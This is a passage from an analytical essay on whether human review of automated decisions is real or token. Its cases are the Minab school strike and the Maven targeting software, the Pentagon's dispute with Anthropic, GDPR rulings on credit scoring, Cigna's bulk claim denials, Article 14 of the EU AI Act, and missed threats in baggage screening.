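Validating a label confirms what a picture shows, such as whether an object is a truck or a missile launcher, but not whether a building still has the use recorded in a database ten years ago. Fixed sites mostly enter strike plans from such databases. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military leaders who say that the Minab base was probably on a list the United States has compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets.

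With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. That is one target every 86 seconds on average, although many teams worked in parallel and had prepared targets in advance. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a celebrated cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS gives no error rate for either cell.

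CSIS argues that the system can speed up decisions without losing rigour. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time obtaining data and only 3% analysing it. If software collects the data, they could spend much longer thinking about each target. But commanders can also use the saved time to strike more targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, as saying that operators now have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence.

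Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said 11 days into the war that, with AI tools, work that used to take hours or days took seconds. He added that "the final decision is always made by a human" (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*), and reporters have since learned nothing about Minab that contradicts him.

### What happened in Minab

The school was one of more than 30 called Shajareh Tayyebeh, which served families close to the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force, or to other state institutions, according to a union representative quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It was separated from the Guard's naval base between 2013 and 2016. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, lists the changes visible to satellites: a new fence, three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The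 watchtowers were gone. The school had also had a website for years.

The first missile struck during morning lessons. The principal reportedly moved the pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and then a second missile hit that room. Just Security counts three hits on the compound, while other reports mention two missiles. It is unclear whether anyone checked the effect of the first missile before the next one arrived. If the Navy had programmed all the missiles beforehand, a single approval covered them all.

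The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Bellingcat, a group that analyses public footage, located a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the neighbouring base that day, and weapons experts matched fragments to the same type of missile. The United States is the only country in the war that analysts know to have Tomahawks. Within a week, the US military's initial assessment also pointed to American forces. In June, however, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." Airwars reports that by that month the government had not formally admitted harming civilians and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

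O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) cites Iranian officials as saying that more than 175 children and teachers died.

### What unnamed officials say about the approvals

In April, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a report on the strike. The Pentagon had still not released any findings when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November. Anyone can inspect the satellite images and missile fragments, but almost everything known about how the target was approved comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

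The Los Angeles Times found that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times, yet nobody corrected its entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

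In September 2026, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration. The officials said that flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed to the strike, but the newsletter's headline mentions only AI.

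Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also said that Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information, but it flagged nothing for Minab. If they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the entry was sound, they showed automation bias and also misunderstood what the software did.

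Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inaccuracies that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as a tacit admission. Companies often add safeguards after accidents they did not cause, so the inference is weak, but the new function shows that an automated check was feasible. How much it would have helped at Minab depends on which data it uses. If it reads only the old file, it can find contradictions there, but it would need a newer image to detect a playground.

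### Warnings that commanders bypassed

In July, sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date, which makes the failure look less like an oversight. Two of the sources told Cohen that the commanders did this for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

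The Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026) gives further details from CNN's account. Both MIDB and MARS showed that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets, so analysts first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats to American forces. Many lower-priority entries, including the school's, were not updated, and some contained ten-year-old information.

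Under pressure, it made sense to start by updating the intelligence on the targets most likely to shoot back. Striking the rest without an update is harder to defend, because a building that nobody had time to check could usually have waited a day. Cooper has since said that the school stood on an active cruise missile base, which may explain the hurry, but also makes current intelligence on the site more important.

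The warnings evidently applied to many entries at once, so they did not identify this particular building as a school. A commander who refused every target with a warning would have rejected valid targets along with bad ones. The right response was to check new images, which would have shown which targets were valid.

This distinction also matters in law. American commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch (2026) says this duty applies under customary law, whatever treaties a country has signed. Just Security argues that the strike probably breached this duty but was probably not a war crime, because nobody seems to have known that the building was a school. It suggests that a more realistic charge is dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law that can rest on negligence. CNN reported the warnings after this analysis was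 published. They would make negligence easier to show, but would not prove that anyone intended to hit a school.

### The case that this was an old kind of failure

In the days after the strike, many commentators suspected that an AI model had chosen the school. They suspected Claude in particular because the Pentagon and Anthropic had just quarrelled in public. Albergotti's sources rejected this explanation in March. They said that people had selected the target in advance, from a list that military lawyers could scrutinise, and that reviewers would normally have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If those reviewers saw only old information, they had little reason to doubt it.

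Outdated targeting data has also been a problem without any AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners reportedly used an outdated map. The Los Angeles Times found that some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the newspaper that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

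Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the important question is how the military makes decisions, whether or not AI is involved. Crootof compares Minab with American strikes that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and ten misidentified civilians in 2021. The military had hired about 166 people to prevent such mistakes, but Hegseth later abolished most of the posts.

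More automation might have saved the school. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public maps and refer anomalies to a person. Albergotti concludes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error.

The evidence that AI nominated the school is poor. Officials called an AI error unlikely, according to Just Security, and a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists in Iran. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, running within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if those reports are right, they do not show that the school was one of those targets.

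But Albergotti's article appeared six months before Bloomberg's and addresses only how the error began. An error can begin with people and survive because others trust software to catch it. The officials Bloomberg cited blame AI only for the error's survival, and Palantir disputes even that. Until the Pentagon releases its report, outsiders cannot tell how many staff expected Maven to catch such errors or whether any of them would otherwise have checked the images.

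Speed matters even if software introduced no new kind of error. Suppose that one entry in every 1,000 wrongly describes a civilian building as military. A force that strikes 100 targets a day would expect to hit such a building once every ten days. At 1,000 targets a day, it would expect to hit one every day until somebody corrected the process. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

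Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment, but by early July it had not ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources called that omission unprecedented for such a notable strike. They also said Central Command restricted access to interviews with those involved, although the interviews might have helped officers who were still choosing targets. An American official said a separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

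### Several approvals of one record

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) coded the building as military, and officers at Central Command took target coordinates from the agency's data. Under American doctrine, targeting officers must confirm that the information is current, a military lawyer reviews the target's legality and a commander approves the strike. Officers can also vet the intelligence, but this step is optional. A former senior official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign, but nobody has established whether Central Command did the vetting.

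On paper, several people had to approve the strike. Each could reasonably have assumed that somebody else had verified the building's use. The lawyer might have relied on the targeting officers, who relied on the DIA, while some of the staff relied on Maven. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's old classification would not have revealed the mistake. The lawyer could still have caught other problems, such as an attack likely to kill too many civilians at a site correctly listed as a base.

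A small calculation shows how little such approvals add. Take a target whose record is wrong, and suppose that each of *n* reviewers has a chance *a* of noticing an error that is visible in the evidence they use. If every reviewer has separate evidence in which the error is visible, the chance that at least one of them stops the strike is

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

Now suppose they all read the same record, and that only a share *r* of errors leave any trace in it, such as a date or a contradictory note. The chance becomes

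$$r\left[1-(1-a)^n\right]$$

which can never exceed *r*, however many people approve the target. The table uses invented values of 50% for *a* and 10% for *r*.

| Number of reviewers | Errors stopped with separate evidence | Errors stopped with one shared record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 9.7% |

On these figures, one person with a fresh photograph catches five times as many errors as five people with the old file. Extra reviewers also wrongly stop more strikes on valid targets. If five independent reviewers each stop 2% of these strikes, together they stop almost 10%. Commanders in a hurry would notice the stopped strikes at once, but might not notice the accidents that the extra reviewers prevented.

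The Patriot batteries in section 4 may have had the same weakness, but Central Command had days rather than a minute, and commercial satellite images showed what distinguished the school from a base. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check sources outside the record.

CNN's account means that mutual reliance cannot be the whole explanation. Commanders who bypass a warning about old data know that a check is missing, though people later in the process may have taken their approval as a sign that the check had been done. Linking the analyst's tool to the target database would deal with the lost note of 2019, but it would not stop a commander from waiving an update. Preventing that would take a rule that blocks a strike on an unverified fixed site, or at least requires a named officer to record why the strike cannot wait.

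Whatever the mix of causes, automatic approval would apparently have led to the same outcome. The missiles would have hit the building because of a classification that was correct when someone first entered it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Shortly before the war, the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose language model Claude was used in Maven, fell out over how much autonomy to allow. Anthropic had brought Claude to classified networks through Palantir in 2024 and signed a further contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Its terms restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two sides renegotiated the contract, the Pentagon wanted to replace those restrictions with permission for "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused.

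The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "Supply Chain Risk". According to CSIS, this requires military contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Trump also ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and CSIS described the results in the first half of 2026 as mixed. By then, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had agreed to supply their technology for classified networks.

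Crootof considers Anthropic's refusal good evidence that the technology is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, since contractors seldom play down what they sell. The Pentagon's demand reflects the principle that the law, not a supplier, should limit how a military uses its tools. Crootof partly agrees, because private companies are a poor safeguard against misuse, and thinks the military itself needs a commitment to preventing harm.

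Neither version of the contract would have changed much at Minab, where people had listed the site, officers produced the coordinates and commanders approved the strike. If Claude had proposed the school, an officer's acceptance would still have kept the software outside the restriction, even if the officer had taken only a few seconds, as B. described doing with Lavender's names. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 similarly exempts weapons whose targets an operator has selected.

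The restriction still gives someone a chance to refuse, which is useful if that person has good information. But a company that wanted its terms to cover decision-support systems would need to specify how that person decides, for example by requiring a recent image from a source other than the target database.

It would also need a way to find out whether the military complied. After American strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson told Airwars that the armed forces could not determine whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. A supplier whose model runs on a classified network would presumably find this even harder.

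## Credit scores and insurance claims: when a human decision counts as automated

A supplier that wants a real human decision behind each use of its software must define what counts as one and check whether it took place. European privacy law has had to do both for ordinary commercial decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article covers a bank that lets software refuse loans but not one whose employees make the decision, so a bank could try to escape it by paying someone to sign whatever the software recommends.

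### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2023. It concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely a consumer is to repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

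A German court asked whether SCHUFA had made an automated decision just by producing the score, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU held that it had, provided the score plays a determining role. Article 22 has three conditions. First, there must be a decision, and the Court read that word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which was not in dispute for SCHUFA's scores. Third, it must significantly affect the person, and the German court had found that too low a score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

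The Court worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ. The bank could not explain it either, because it generally does not have the information.

Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. According to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court left the German judges to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

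The CJEU asked how far the score settles the outcome, not how long a loan officer spends on each application or what the officer reads. Its question is close to asking about effective autonomy, which was high for SCHUFA even though it had no nominal autonomy over anyone's loan. An outsider can apply this test without seeing inside the bank. However, the test can't distinguish officers who never think from officers who check every file and find the scores sound, because both would refuse nearly everyone with a low score. This doesn't harm OQ, who needs the explanation either way, but it gives a bank little reason to pay for careful officers.

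In February 2025, the Court ruled on what a person in OQ's position can find out. An Austrian phone company had turned down a customer because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet scored her too low, according to Langenbucher and Bauer's *Explaining Credit Scores*. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, but not to the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025*. It suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A loan officer given the same explanation would also have something to check.

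### Authority, competence and the British wording

In 2019 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, summarised its own and the European regulators' guidance as requiring human reviewers to weigh up the recommendation, not routinely apply it, and have the "authority and competence" to go against it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, authority is a kind of causal power and competence is part of epistemic access. The phrase leaves out their other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions.

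Britain has since put the idea into law. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The test must take into account how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers may specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement. The Act also made automated decisions easier to take. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, in effect since 5 February 2026. The safeguards entitle people to information about the decision, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

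The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. The rules on automation do not apply to their decisions if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", even if the officer who has that opportunity never uses it.

The ICO interprets the main test in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer must be able to change the decision before it takes effect, must understand the system's limitations and must take account of the data behind the output. These requirements apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because designers finish their work long before anyone applies. Here the ICO disagrees with Wood, for whom setting a machine's rules in advance can be a way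 to control it. Wood's aim is for the user's intentions to be carried out, while the ICO's is for a person to consider the applicant.

The ICO also spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about how they use software to sort job applications, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most believed that their software only supported human decisions. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO gives the example of a manager who has been trained to review every candidate. The software marks each one red, amber or green. The manager studies the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, although the same manager properly reviewed the green candidates on the same screen.

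A manager who works this way may notice that the software overrated a weak candidate but will hardly ever find a strong one it underrated. The employer will not discover that mistake later either, because it never sees rejected candidates at work.

### Cigna's bulk denials

In many American states, an insurer's doctor must review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported on how Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, handled this review for some cheaper tests and treatments. Cigna's system, called PXDX (procedure-to-diagnosis), used a list of the procedures the company would accept for each diagnosis. Software compared claims with the list and sent mismatches to a company doctor for refusal. Former employees said the doctors signed the refusals in batches without seeing patient records, and one said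 it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Reviewing each claim for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for those two months.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician with bone pain, received one of these refusals. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although a patient would seem to need a test to document one. An outside reviewer read the file and overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

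PXDX could save money only if refusing a claim was cheap. A conventional refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list and estimated that this would add 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a proper review cost even $200, reviewing all those claims would have cost almost $3.6 million. On those figures, the plan would save money only if the doctors did much less than a proper review.

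Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the list, told ProPublica that it let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each one by hand would be an "administrative hassle". This is a reasonable argument for using the list, since a good rule applied consistently may treat patients better than a tired doctor would. But it is a weak justification for the doctor's signature, which indicated to patients that a doctor had judged their case.

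Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX existed to speed up payment for routine screenings and that no patient went without care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients then sued. In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and that they could rely on policies based on current research.

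In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd, of a federal court in California, dismissed the patients' claim for benefits. According to Cigna, he found that they could not point to anything in their plans that guaranteed payment or prohibited a system like PXDX. But he allowed some of them to pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to its members and violated California's unfair competition law. The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

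At that stage, a judge asks only whether the patients' allegations, if true, would amount to a breach, so the ruling does not establish what the doctors did. The dispute over whether the case can cover a whole class of patients will run into 2027, with the last written arguments due in March under the schedule proposed in the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the system and the working conditions of the person who oversees it. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, a category that includes software for judging creditworthiness. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

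- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, a term the article itself uses;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

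These provisions deal mostly with what an overseer is able to do. A company can meet much of Article 14 with a clear screen, a manual and an override button without knowing how many errors its overseers catch. On automation bias, the article requires only that overseers be enabled to remain aware of it, but the students in Skitka's flight simulator (section 4) knew that their aid was imperfect and still followed its wrong advice.

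A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The checks must be separate because a second person adds little by countersigning the first one's conclusion. Even so, both may be comparing the same blurred photograph, much as the officers in the Minab case read the same old record. National or EU law may also waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do great harm.

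The Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which according to the National Law Review include employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

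The postponement also affects AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that agents do not necessarily count as high-risk, and describes the Act's approach to oversight as ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people.

PXDX might escape these rules. The Act lists pricing and risk assessment for health insurance as high-risk but does not mention the handling of private insurance claims. It also defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its output, and Cigna's software may only have looked up pairs of codes. Cigna (2025) denies in its answer to the lawsuit that PXDX is an "algorithm". Similarly, under the ICO's draft guidance, if a shop decides which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the others, the shop made the decision. Cigna could argue that its executives likewise made the decision when they wrote the list,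 but it would then be harder to maintain that a doctor decided each claim.

### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks laws of this kind can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and finds three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by machine, as the GDPR does. Others require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the output. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took this approach in 2016, when it let judges consider a defendant's risk score as long as the score did not determine the sentence. A third group requires human input to be meaningful.

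Green objects to all three because people mostly cannot provide the oversight they call for. The research Green reviews suggests that people struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is, defer to it when it is wrong and often override it when it is right. A rule that relies on human oversight therefore gives little protection. Agencies can also use such a rule to justify adopting a system too unreliable to run alone, because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who signed, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Green adds to Elish's account that the promise of a human operator helps get the system approved in the first place.

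Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. If no such evidence existed, it would have to run experiments. The public could then examine the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

This would have exposed the weakness of a system like PXDX early, since it would have been hard to show that a doctor who sees no records catches wrong refusals. Green writes about governments, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The proposal is slow, however, and an experiment with volunteers may overstate how well reviewers perform, because they know that someone is watching. It could also hold algorithms to a standard that the existing process has never met. If unaided loan officers make more mistakes than a score with a mediocre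 reviewer, a long delay means that more applicants are wrongly judged in the meantime.

Crootof, whose view of the Minab strike appears in section 6, replies to this pessimism in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), written with Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. They agree that lawmakers too often add a person to an automated system and assume the result will combine the strengths of human and machine. But catching errors is only one of nine roles they identify for that person. A person may also take over when the system fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people affected, bear responsibility, stand in for human values, slow the process down, help users deal with the system or keep a job.

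Human reviewers in different roles need different rules. An officer who is meant to catch errors needs evidence that the software lacks and the power to act on it. An officer who explains refusals to applicants needs to understand the score but not necessarily to overrule it. If the aim is to slow decisions down, even a reviewer with no special knowledge may help, but a target for clearing claims quickly would defeat that aim. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state the reviewer's purpose and design the job around it, as regulators have long done for railways and nuclear plants.

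This answers Green's argument only in part. It shows that a reviewer who misses errors may still be worth having, and that a single test of "meaningful" involvement cannot fit every case. But a doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds gives no reasons of their own, shows the patient no respect and barely slows anything down. Such a doctor only bears responsibility, which is the role Green worries about. A law that named the role would at least make it clear that this is all the doctor does. For roles that involve catching errors, Green's demand for evidence still makes sense.

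### Telling real review from token review

The easiest evidence is a count of decisions, which can rule out a real review but can't prove one. One Cigna doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to the company's own scorecard. Over 40 working days of eight hours each, even a doctor who did nothing else could have spent an average of at most 9.5 seconds on each claim. This limit doesn't depend on the disputed average of 1.2 seconds, but it does depend on the scorecard, whose figures Cigna has not explained.

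Access logs can show whether a doctor opened the patient's record, which review times alone cannot. If the doctor never opened it, and the reason to pay was only in that record, the doctor could not have found it. Internal documents can also show what an employer rewarded. Cigna's monthly scorecards recorded how fast each doctor cleared PXDX cases. A scorecard like that gives reviewers a reason not to use their legal powers, even when they have full authority over the decision.

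For credit scores, an investigator could compare people just above and just below the lender's cut-off. If a bank approves 94% of applicants who score 501 and 6% of those who score 499, the score alone must have determined the outcome of about 88 of every 100 applications near the cut-off, because two points hardly distinguish one borrower from another. If officers gave real weight to the rest of the file, the two rates would be much closer. Economists use this method, called regression discontinuity, to study exam results and welfare rules, and it requires only the bank's existing records. It is also better evidence than the finding in SCHUFA that low scores nearly always led to refusal, since it separates the effect of the score from the effect of being a bad risk. But it measures only how much the score matters near the cut-off, so it would not detect an officer who ignored the score and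 decided at random.

Appeals give limited information about errors because few people appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of people to contest a PXDX refusal. A congressional letter to Cigna, reported by ProPublica, cited an overturn rate of about 80% for appeals over treatment that needed approval in advance. If PXDX appeals succeeded at the same rate, they would show that 4% of all PXDX refusals were wrong and 1% were right. They would provide no evidence about the other 95%, so the true share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

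Independent doctors with the full records could re-examine a random sample of 400 refusals that nobody had appealed and estimate the share of wrong ones to within about five percentage points. At $300 each, the reviews would cost $120,000. Adding a second sample, drawn from claims that the software flagged but the insurer's doctors decided to pay, would allow them to estimate the detection rate and the false-stop rate. Planted cases with known answers, like those used to test airport screeners, could provide the same estimates during routine work.

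Under the GDPR, a company must be able to demonstrate that it complies. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes how the ICO applied this principle to human reviewers in 2019. If reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. A company that keeps no records of its reviewers' assessments therefore risks having their decisions treated as solely automated.

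In the United States, the burden of showing that an algorithm handled a claim falls largely on the patient. Some insurers have denied that one handled the claims in question, and Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that proving otherwise can be difficult. The plaintiffs in California have obtained nearly 2.1 million pages of documents from Cigna, but they first had to know there was something to look for. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), one of them says he learned about PXDX only from ProPublica's article.

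## Baggage screening: rare threats and planted tests

Cigna's doctors and the officers who used Lavender approved decisions in seconds without looking at the evidence. Airport screeners, by contrast, look at an X-ray image of each bag before letting it through or sending it to be searched by hand. A false stop delays a passenger by a few minutes, while a missed bomb can bring down an aircraft. Even attentive screeners miss threats, partly because real threats are so rare.

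### The prevalence effect

The rarer a target is, the more likely people are to miss it. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Volunteers searched cluttered images, made to resemble X-rayed luggage, for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see.

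Some of these misses may come from pressing the wrong key. People who answer "no" almost every time start to answer too quickly, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts that this explains the effect in some circumstances. But people also search less when targets are rare, looking at fewer objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

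Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested specialists who read mammograms. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of the study, reports that the specialists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a test where it was common.

People also miss a target more often when that kind of target is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players search bags for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty of the items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted those only 27% of the time.

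### The threshold for stopping a bag

In Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware*, Wolfe compares this behaviour to that of a foraging animal, which keeps looking for berries where it knows there are some and gives up where there never are any. Similar reasoning applies to how much evidence a screener should demand. Let *p* be the share of bags that contain a threat. A screener who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would stop a bag only if its image were at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to come from a bag with a threat as from a harmless one. That ratio is 1 when half of all bags contain a threat and 99 when one in a hundred does.

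However, this rule treats a missed bomb and a needless search as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times worse, the ratio for one threat in a hundred falls back to 1. But people seem to adjust to how often threats appear without adjusting enough for how bad a miss would be.

In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) observed the adjustment in 71 professional screeners. Each inspected images for an hour twice, once with threats in half the images and once with threats in one in eight. When threats were rarer, the screeners stopped fewer of them and fewer harmless bags, and decided faster. Buser had told them how common threats would be, but their threshold for stopping a bag kept shifting during the first 20 minutes, so they apparently had to experience the rate to adjust to it.

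A simple model shows how much a screener's threshold for stopping bags matters. Suppose the screener gives each image a score for how threatening it looks and stops every bag that scores above the threshold. Harmless bags score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and bags with threats score 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.54. The averages are invented, but the ratio of the standard deviations, 0.65, is Buser's estimate.

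| Threshold | Detection rate | False-stop rate | Apparent sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 16% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 74% | 2.3% | 2.65 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.1% | 3.0 |

The screener sees equally well in all three rows, but catches 90% of threats in the first and half of them in the last. The final column shows a trap for anyone who evaluates reviewers. The standard measure of sensitivity, d′, assumes that both kinds of bag have the same spread of scores, so it suggests that the screener improves as the misses increase. Buser's data showed the same implausible improvement. Buser therefore prefers a corrected measure,

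$$d_a=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;\bigl[z(d)-s\,z(f)\bigr]$$

where *d* and *f* are the detection and false-stop rates, *s* is the ratio of the spreads and *z* converts a rate into standard deviations. With *s* at 0.65, it equals 2.3 in every row.

### Attention over a long watch

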